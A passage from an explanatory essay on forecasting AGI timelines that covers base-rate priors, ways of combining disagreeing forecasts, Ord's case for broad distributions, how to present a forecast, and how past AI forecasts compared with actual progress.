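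(n + 1) / (n + 1 + m)

which is the gamma formula with a = 1 and b = n + 1.

If each year since 1956, when the field of AI got its name, counts as one trial, there had been 65 failures by the end of 2020. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 would then be 16/82, or about 20%. But the rule starts by assuming a 50% chance of AGI in 1956 itself, which implies a 91% chance within ten years, and hardly anyone would accept either figure.

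Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, adapted this approach to produce more sensible starting points, mainly by choosing a lower chance of success for the first trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that his framework also treats the development of AGI as a sequence of trials that each succeed or fail. If the first trial's chance were one in 300, for example, the calculation above would give about 4% by 2036 instead of 20%.

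In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) gave a central estimate of about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and a range of 1% to 18% under other plausible assumptions. He varied the year when serious research began and tried counting trials in researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years. One version allowed for AGI being impossible. Davidson defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the human cost.

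In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 76% chance of reaching a fairly similar threshold by January 2037. Most of the difference comes from what each man counted as evidence. Davidson's method deliberately ignores most of what is known about particular AI systems, so his 8% is meant as a starting estimate, which a forecaster might then adjust after looking at those systems. It is also more than five years old.

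A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that there was no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the method "useless". This is a fair criticism of the exact percentages, which depend on choices that nobody can test. It applies less to the general lesson that unsuccessful effort should lower the estimated chance of success from each further unit of effort. Counting effort instead of years also helps explain why the hazard rate could rise at first. If the number of researchers and chips grows quickly enough each year, the chance of success per year can rise even as the chance per unit of effort falls.

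### Combining forecasts that disagree

A reader who trusts two forecasters has to combine their dates, and the obvious methods give different answers. Suppose both forecasts have constant hazard rates, one with a median of 3 years and the other with a median of 24 years.

For each future year, she could average the two forecasters' probabilities that AGI will have arrived by then. Or she could average their years, taking the midpoint of the two 10th percentiles, then of the two medians, and so on.

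| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance within one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 21% |
| Late forecaster | 3.6 | 24 | 80 | 3% |
| Average of their probabilities | 0.8 | 7 | 56 | 12% |
| Average of their years | 2 | 13.5 | 45 | 5% |

The medians differ by more than six years even though the reader weights both people equally each time. Averaging years also more than halves the chance of AGI within a year, which would matter a lot to anyone preparing for an early arrival.

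Averaging probabilities makes sense if the two forecasters hold rival theories and one of them is roughly right. The early forecaster might believe that AI will soon do most AI research, while the late one believes that it will run short of computing power. If the reader can't tell who is right, she should give some probability to both theories, including the very early and very late dates that only one forecaster expects. Ten years without AGI would then count heavily against the early forecaster, and the reader's median remaining wait would grow from 7 years to almost 20. Disagreement between forecasters fattens the tail in the same way as one forecaster's uncertainty about the hazard rate.

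Averaging years suits a different case, in which both people are estimating the same thing in the same way, each with some random error. If two builders quote 10 and 14 weeks for the same kitchen, they probably agree on what the work involves, and 12 weeks is a sensible guess. The averaged forecast keeps the shape that the two forecasts share. The method fails if someone gives a substantial chance of "never". A forecaster who puts that chance at 20%, for example, has no 90th-percentile year to average.

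Most disputes about AGI seem to reflect rival theories more than random error, so averaging probabilities is usually the better choice. AI Impacts combines its survey answers this way. In his essay for Forethought, Ord says people could do a lot worse than to combine the 2023 curves of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil in the same way.

The weights can differ. Epoch AI published a review of influential forecasts with its staff's subjective weights for them. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), each member of the AI Futures Project weighted three ways of setting up the group's model, which combines them into one overall forecast. Such weights are judgements, so they are worth publishing with the result. They should be lower for forecasters who mostly follow one another's views.

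### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord thinks almost everyone should have a broad, lopsided forecast like this. In his March 2026 essay, he argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution over dates, and that siding with either "short" or "long" timelines is a mistake.

He argues that a forecaster who gives a narrow range must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people understand the question better than she does. Yet when two equally good experts disagree, each is closer to the truth half the time. Experts also know different things. AI researchers understand the systems, psychologists understand human abilities, and economists have studied earlier waves of automation, so nobody is in a good position to judge all the evidence alone.

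Ord adds that many of the experts have broad forecasts. In Epoch AI's 2023 summary of about ten leading estimates, every 80% interval spanned at least 50 years. Even Kokotajlo's newer forecast, the narrowest that he cites, has an 80% interval that runs from nine months to 14 years.

Giving experts unequal weights still produces a broad forecast. Someone who has seen an AI company's internal data may know far more than an economist who hasn't, and Ord's "half the time" wouldn't apply to the two of them. But if the reader in the earlier example gave the early forecaster 80% of the weight and the late one 20%, the combined median would be 4 years and the 90th percentile 25, which were also Kokotajlo's figures in early 2026. To rule out very late dates, she would have to be almost certain that the late forecaster was wrong, and greater expertise rarely justifies that.

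Wiblin raised a better objection in the interview, which was that the AI Futures Project has spent much more time modelling rapid progress than slow progress, so the late part of its members' forecasts may be little more than an allowance for being wrong. It is also unclear whether they expect late dates because of technical difficulty or something like a war. Ord replied that he didn't think they were saying much about wars. He suspects that many forecasters are really estimating when companies could build AGI if nothing stopped them. He finds it credible that people will decide not to build it, and thinks this possibility alone gives at least a 10% chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2040.

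Wiblin is right that forecasters' agreement about the width of the late tail is weak evidence if none of them has thought hard about it. But if they left out deliberate delays, their late dates should be even later.

### Planning with a broad forecast

Critics also complain that a broad forecast gives people little guidance. A minister who hears that AGI could arrive next year or in 25 years might reasonably ask what to do. Ord worries that she will choose whichever date suits her, or wait until the experts agree. He compares her to the mayor of a town near a volcano that has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't carry on as if it won't erupt just because the experts also consider that possible. In the interview, Ord adds that the town needs an evacuation plan now, because an eruption within a year would leave no time to build defences against the lava. The town should also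 start building those defences now, so that it doesn't waste the time if the eruption is ten years away.

The same reasoning applies to one person's choice of project. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have much influence, counting from planning to a year or more after publication. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. In early 2026, Kokotajlo forecast about a 55% chance of top-expert AI within five years, so a book that became worthless when such AI arrived would keep only about 45% of its value. The book could still be worth writing if it would otherwise be more than about twice as valuable as the author's best short project.

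*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises Ord's general rule that an early arrival might reduce a five-year project's expected value by 20% or even 50%, but this matters little if the project would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much. Ord also thinks people give too much weight to the regret they would feel if AI made years of their work pointless. Their decision could still have been right when they made it.

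Some plans make sense only if AGI arrives within a certain period. Ord says that trying to build a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if AGI is two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away. American controls on chip exports to China could slow China in the short run but backfire by 2035, because China would have had 13 years to build its own industry. Since one person can't prepare for every case, Ord recommends that people specialise, with some working on emergencies and others on institutions that take a decade to build, as long as somebody covers each plausible period.

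The strongest argument for concentrating on early dates is that work may achieve more if AGI comes soon. Few people are working on the problem today, governments are unprepared, and the next two years are fairly easy to foresee, which helps with planning. Ord accepts much of this. He says neglect can matter more than the chance of finishing too late, and that governments should do far more to prepare for an early arrival. But he thinks people who already work on AI safety are preparing for it heavily, and may have gone from sensibly hedging against it to betting on it.

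Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, examines the argument in more detail by comparing how much a person's work would achieve if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date leaves more time for money, researchers and knowledge to accumulate. The note estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and nine more years at that pace would multiply its resources by 2.4 to 7.5. But governments and charities would probably also do more about the problem on their own in that time.

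The note estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because very early automation makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. According to the note, experienced people who can start at once could plausibly achieve the larger cut. It suggests that funders should give more weight to the middle date, because money is hard to spend well quickly, and that people trying to improve the future in other ways should focus on dates ten or more years away.

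These estimates are very uncertain, and they don't account for how likely each world is. Ord's forecast gives a 10% chance of transformative AI in the next 3 years and a 40% chance in the 9 years after that. Work aimed at the first period would have to achieve four times as much if AI arrived then to be as worthwhile as work aimed at the second.

Forecasters should keep that calculation separate from the forecast. Ord suspects that many disagreements about timelines come from mixing the two. People who worry about an early arrival focus on the next few years because the stakes are high, and more cautious people reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both groups can be right even if they share the same distribution. If a forecaster moves her date earlier because early dates matter more, her readers may adjust for the stakes again.

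### What to publish

Ord's one-line summary of the evidence is "We don't know." He admits that this conveys less than a distribution does, but thinks it misleads people less than a single year would. Most people hear "four years" as three to five. They also treat a named year as a deadline, and may dismiss the forecaster if it passes without AGI.

The forecaster should state her definition, the date of the forecast and any conditions, then give five percentiles and the chance that AGI comes after 2100 or never. "AGI between 2028 and 2040" includes none of these, but adding them takes only a few lines. Here is one way to rewrite that forecast, with invented numbers.

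| Item | Illustrative forecast |
|---|---|
| Definition | AI able to do 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2026, at no more than the human cost, whether or not employers use it |
| Date of forecast | 1 December 2026 |
| Conditions | None: the forecast allows for wars, new laws, shortages and deliberate pauses |
| 10% chance | By the end of 2028 |
| 25% chance | By the end of 2031 |
| 50% chance | By the end of 2036 |
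| 75% chance | By the end of 2050 |
| 90% chance | By the end of 2085 |
| After 2100 or never | 8% |

This forecaster gives only about a 54% chance that AGI will arrive from 2028 to 2040. She puts about 5% before 2028 and about 41% after 2040, a split that readers could not have inferred from the original phrase. In conversation, she could shorten her forecast to "a one in ten chance by 2028, even odds by 2036, and a one in ten chance that it takes until after 2085".

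The last row is necessary because a percentile can't express "never". If she thought there was a 12% chance that AGI would never arrive, her forecast would have no 90th percentile. She should then write "not reached" in the 90th percentile row instead of inventing a distant year.

The date of the forecast lets readers update it later. If 2036 ends without AGI and they have learned nothing else, the remaining 50% of her probability lies after that year. Half of it falls before the end of 2050 and half after, so her old 75th percentile becomes the new median.

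## How past AI forecasts have turned out

People still disagree about whether AGI exists, so they have not agreed on whether any forecast of its arrival was right. Readers have to judge the forecasters by their other predictions, such as test scores and company revenues, and by how their AGI dates have changed over the years. Many of the people who graded these predictions had also made some of them, and they chose what to count.

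### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with his own predictions and those of superforecasters, AI experts, the public and company leaders. Almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Todd's formal forecasts come from LEAP, an expert panel he joined in August 2025.

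| What people predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most people 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
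| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most people 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Only the company leaders were generally too optimistic, and Todd thinks only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. A threefold error adds only a year to a six-month forecast, but it would turn three years into nine. Dario Amodei spoke in 2023 of something close to AGI within two to three years, and in January 2025 he was still giving the same range.

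Todd identifies two mistakes in his forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also expected test scores to rise by a steady number of points. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 10% three years later, while doubling every year gives 32%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. His one forecast that may prove too high is $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

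He has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. A review finding that progress was even faster than he expected supports that article. The misses also aren't independent, because most of them come from the continuation of the faster trend. Two of the five measures are tests of mathematics and programming, where models have improved most.

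The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the panel, reports a similar error in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years early. However, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a commenter pointed out that earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them. Todd's 53% is presumably for a different set of problems.

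The institute also reviewed forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and subject experts had underestimated progress on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

The panel did better on time horizons. Lee reports that experts predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so the model had nearly reached the predicted level more than seven months early.

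### Faster than most forecasts and slower than AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the first year of their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as they had forecast. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate was about 75%.

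The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 33 months after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 51 months, until mid-2029, and at 75% it would take 44 months, until the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo put superintelligence later, in mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down.

AI progress can be faster than most forecasters expected but slower than in this scenario. Suppose the typical panelist expects a test score to rise by 10 points in a year, the scenario has it rising by 40, and it actually rises by 30. Progress is then three times as fast as the panelist expected and 75% as fast as in the scenario.

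The authors also had some reason to expect progress to lag behind the scenario. Todd notes that it describes the course of events they thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast.

The results varied a great deal by measure.

- On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.
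- OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario had a leading company reaching it in June.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Todd adds that in September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, while the scenario gave the largest company $38 billion.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had first published, which contained an error.

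AI also sped up AI research less than the scenario predicted. The gap is partly due to timing, because the scenario was published before a METR study led the AI Futures Project to lower its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was then close to the scenario's original starting figure, as if nothing had improved. The AI Futures Project said in a reply to readers that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

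The 65% also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they think this is a worse indicator. The choice of method therefore changes the result about as much as the extra data available by July.

Other people who took fast progress seriously made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by the website AI Digest, which was partly meant to track a worldview like that of *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the survey's respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 81%. Respondents also underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. So "almost everyone underestimated progress"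 fairly summarises Todd's measures, but is too simple as a summary of all the measures.

### Milestones that AI researchers dated

The AI Impacts surveys allow a check over a longer period, because they have asked researchers since 2016 to predict when AI will reach specific milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the forecasts for 32 of these milestones in June 2023. Those from the 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 looked very good. By his count, their dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, and only one result fell outside their 90% intervals. They correctly expected AI to write a high school history essay in 2023.

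The researchers surveyed in 2022 did much worse. When Alexander wrote in mid-2023, AI had already achieved nine of the 32 milestones, all before the researchers' median dates and eight of them outside their 90% intervals. Beating the median dates is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because the earliest of those dates was 2024 and no milestone could yet have been late. The eight results outside the intervals are a serious problem, because well-calibrated researchers would expect only about three of the 32 milestones to arrive before the date to which they gave a 10% chance.

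Much of the error in the survey's forecasts is due to ChatGPT, which came out three months later and achieved five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. The researchers also predicted that AI would beat top poker players in 2027, but a system called Pluribus had already done so in 2019.

Alexander suspects that people asked about a hard problem choose a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. For something that happened in 2023, a forecast of "about six years" would have been nearly right if made in 2016 but about five years too late if made in 2022. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later, half of the six years that had passed. The order in which the researchers expected AI to achieve the milestones also had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the real order, so asking which human abilities AI will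 master last may tell us little about when AGI will arrive.

Some grades depend on how the forecast was worded. Alexander counted the milestone for the video game StarCraft, which was to beat the best human players, as not achieved. The annual *State of AI Report* had predicted a breakthrough in learning to play the game, and it counted that prediction as a success because DeepMind's system beat one of the strongest players 5–0.

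The most striking newer evidence comes from mathematics. In 2016, researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal by 2066, but in 2022 they moved that date to 2037. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054.

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and in October it claimed hundreds of other results. Mathematicians may need several years to confirm the Navier–Stokes solution. If even a few of the other results are correct and important enough for a top journal, the date forecast in 2016 was 40 years too late and the one forecast in 2022 was 11 years too late. Todd was wrong here too. He had given a famous problem only a 7% chance of being solved by the end of 2027.

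Other milestones came later than expected. In 2016 the researchers thought AI would beat the best Angry Birds players by 2020 and fold laundry as well as people do by about 2021. Neither had happened when Alexander wrote in 2023.

### Whether AGI is always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the oldest from around 1950. More than a third but fewer than half of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. The dataset is small for six decades and includes only people who chose to publish a date. Alexander cites a related joke, Platt's Law, that transformative AI is always 30 years away.

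Some forecasts since 2020 fit this pattern. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model put transformative AI about 30 years away. In December 2024, the AI Impacts researchers put human-level AI 18 years away, and in 2026 LEAP's experts put AGI 24 years away. Kokotajlo, Ord and the Metaculus forecasters predicted shorter waits, which do not fit.

A better test is whether the predicted wait stays the same over time. If researchers always said "20 years", their date would move one year later every year. Instead, the wait in the AI Impacts surveys more than halved between 2022 and the end of 2024, so it must have passed through the range that Armstrong and Sotala found. The Metaculus median has also moved much closer, though in jumps. Alexander describes forecasters there cutting about 20 years from their date after GPT-3 came out, then adding 15 back for no clear reason. Forecasters now seem to respond to events,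 but not very steadily.

### A prediction that nobody can grade

All the predictions so far had some test attached, but the "AGI 2027" in Benaich's latest *State of AI Report* has none. Benaich grades his predictions a year later, and each should name an event, a threshold and a deadline, according to the State of AI Report (2026) page on its accuracy. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed.

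The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine predictions, the last of which is about AGI, but gives no definition or threshold for it. The deadline is also unclear. It could be October 2027, when that year's report would usually appear, or the end of the year. The other eight predictions name events, such as a US state passing a law that makes businesses accept cancellations from consumers' AI agents.

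A threshold makes a prediction easier to score, as one of Benaich's failed predictions from the previous year shows. He had predicted that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales, and that spending on advertising for such agents would reach $5 billion. Agents started to buy things for people, but nobody could establish that either figure had been reached, so he recorded a miss. Readers learned that the change was real but still small. If people disagree at the end of 2027 about whether AGI has arrived, readers will learn nothing about Benaich's judgement.

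Lee suggests two defences of the line. It may be more of a declaration for the report's tenth anniversary than a measurement, and leaving out a definition could be the honest choice because any definition would largely decide the answer. The second defence is weak, because a reader who sees no definition will supply one. For example, *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」*, from the Hong Kong outlet etnet, defines AGI as AI that exceeds the broad level of human intelligence and presents the report as very sure that it will arrive in 2027. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) is more careful about a closely related matter, writing that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement by AI. He invests in AI companies, so he may gain if people expect rapid progress.

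A forecast of AGI can still be useful if it includes smaller predictions. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, made several. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts three as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. The scorecard states what evidence would change each verdict.

### From test scores to jobs

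Most of the forecasts that underestimated the speed of AI progress were about test scores. Many definitions of AGI instead set thresholds based on the work AI can do. There is less evidence on how forecasts of that kind have turned out, and the results are more mixed.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for AI agents. They became very good at coding and research, but AI browsers struggled to attract users, and a trial of Walmart shopping through ChatGPT had disappointing results.

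Part of the difference is that a test can leave out what an employer needs. Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), which covers a different report with a similar name, says that AI now fixes 96% of the bugs on SWE-bench Verified, up from 4% in late 2023. METR showed fixes that had passed the test to the software's maintainers, who would have rejected about half. If that share still held, maintainers would accept fixes for fewer than half of the bugs.

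Companies had hoped that training AI on problems with checkable answers would also improve it at messier work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that models got much better at mathematics, logic and coding during 2025, but that these gains mostly didn't carry over to other work. This helps explain why several forecasters changed their AGI forecasts to later dates that year, even though test scores were beating expectations.

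The main evidence on the other side is AI companies' revenue, an economic measure that grew faster than superforecasters expected and faster than *AI 2027* predicted. But a firm can spend heavily on AI and keep all its staff, so revenue is a weak guide to when AI could replace them.

A sceptic can also claim an excellent record over much the same period, because he uses different measures. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He stresses that agents remained unreliable and that few AI companies made a profit, which Todd's test scores don't contradict. But Marcus did badly in the areas that Todd's measures cover. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

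It is even harder to predict when events that depend on governments and investors will happen. An analysis of the *State of AI Report*'s predictions up to 2024 gave half marks for partial successes. Predictions about industry scored 75% and those about research 63%, while those about geopolitics and investment each scored 38%, though there were only four in each of these last two categories. Many of the missed predictions came true later. In 2018 Benaich predicted that access to Asian chip makers would become part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this took until about 2022. Forecasters could easily make the same mistake if their threshold for AGI depends on new laws or on large firms changing how they work.

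### Earlier medians or wider intervals

Forecasters who define AGI as passing a list of tests should probably move their dates earlier if they have not revised them since early 2025. Those who have already adjusted their dates for the new results should not count the same evidence twice.

Past forecasts don't support correcting AGI dates by a fixed factor, because the factor depends too much on the measure. Todd expected AI to need more than four years to reach about 97% on FrontierMath, and it came close in 13 months. Shortening LEAP's 24-year forecast by the same ratio would put AGI about six years away or less. Progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted, so a correction based on that forecast would move AGI dates later.

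For thresholds defined by jobs or the economy, the record gives a stronger reason to widen the interval. Researchers in 2022 gave ranges that were far too narrow, and forecasts missed in different directions on different measures. AI also seems harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis that compared Metaculus forecasters with Laplace's rule on 1,373 yes-or-no questions. The forecasters beat the rule by 1.25 points over all questions but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI, though those may have been harder.

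Widening a forecast interval on the early side also makes the median earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance by 2028, then decides she has been too confident, raises this to 20%, and scales down the probabilities for later years in proportion. Her new median is the year that used to be her 44th percentile, while her 90th percentile hardly changes. To allow for slow adoption too, she would have to add probability to the late years, which would move the median later again.

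The Forecasting Research Institute wants to find out which panelists were most accurate on its technical questions and what those panelists believe about other topics. If they expect AGI sooner than the others do, that would be a reason to move the median forecast earlier, provided that skill at predicting test scores carries over to predicting what AI can do at work.
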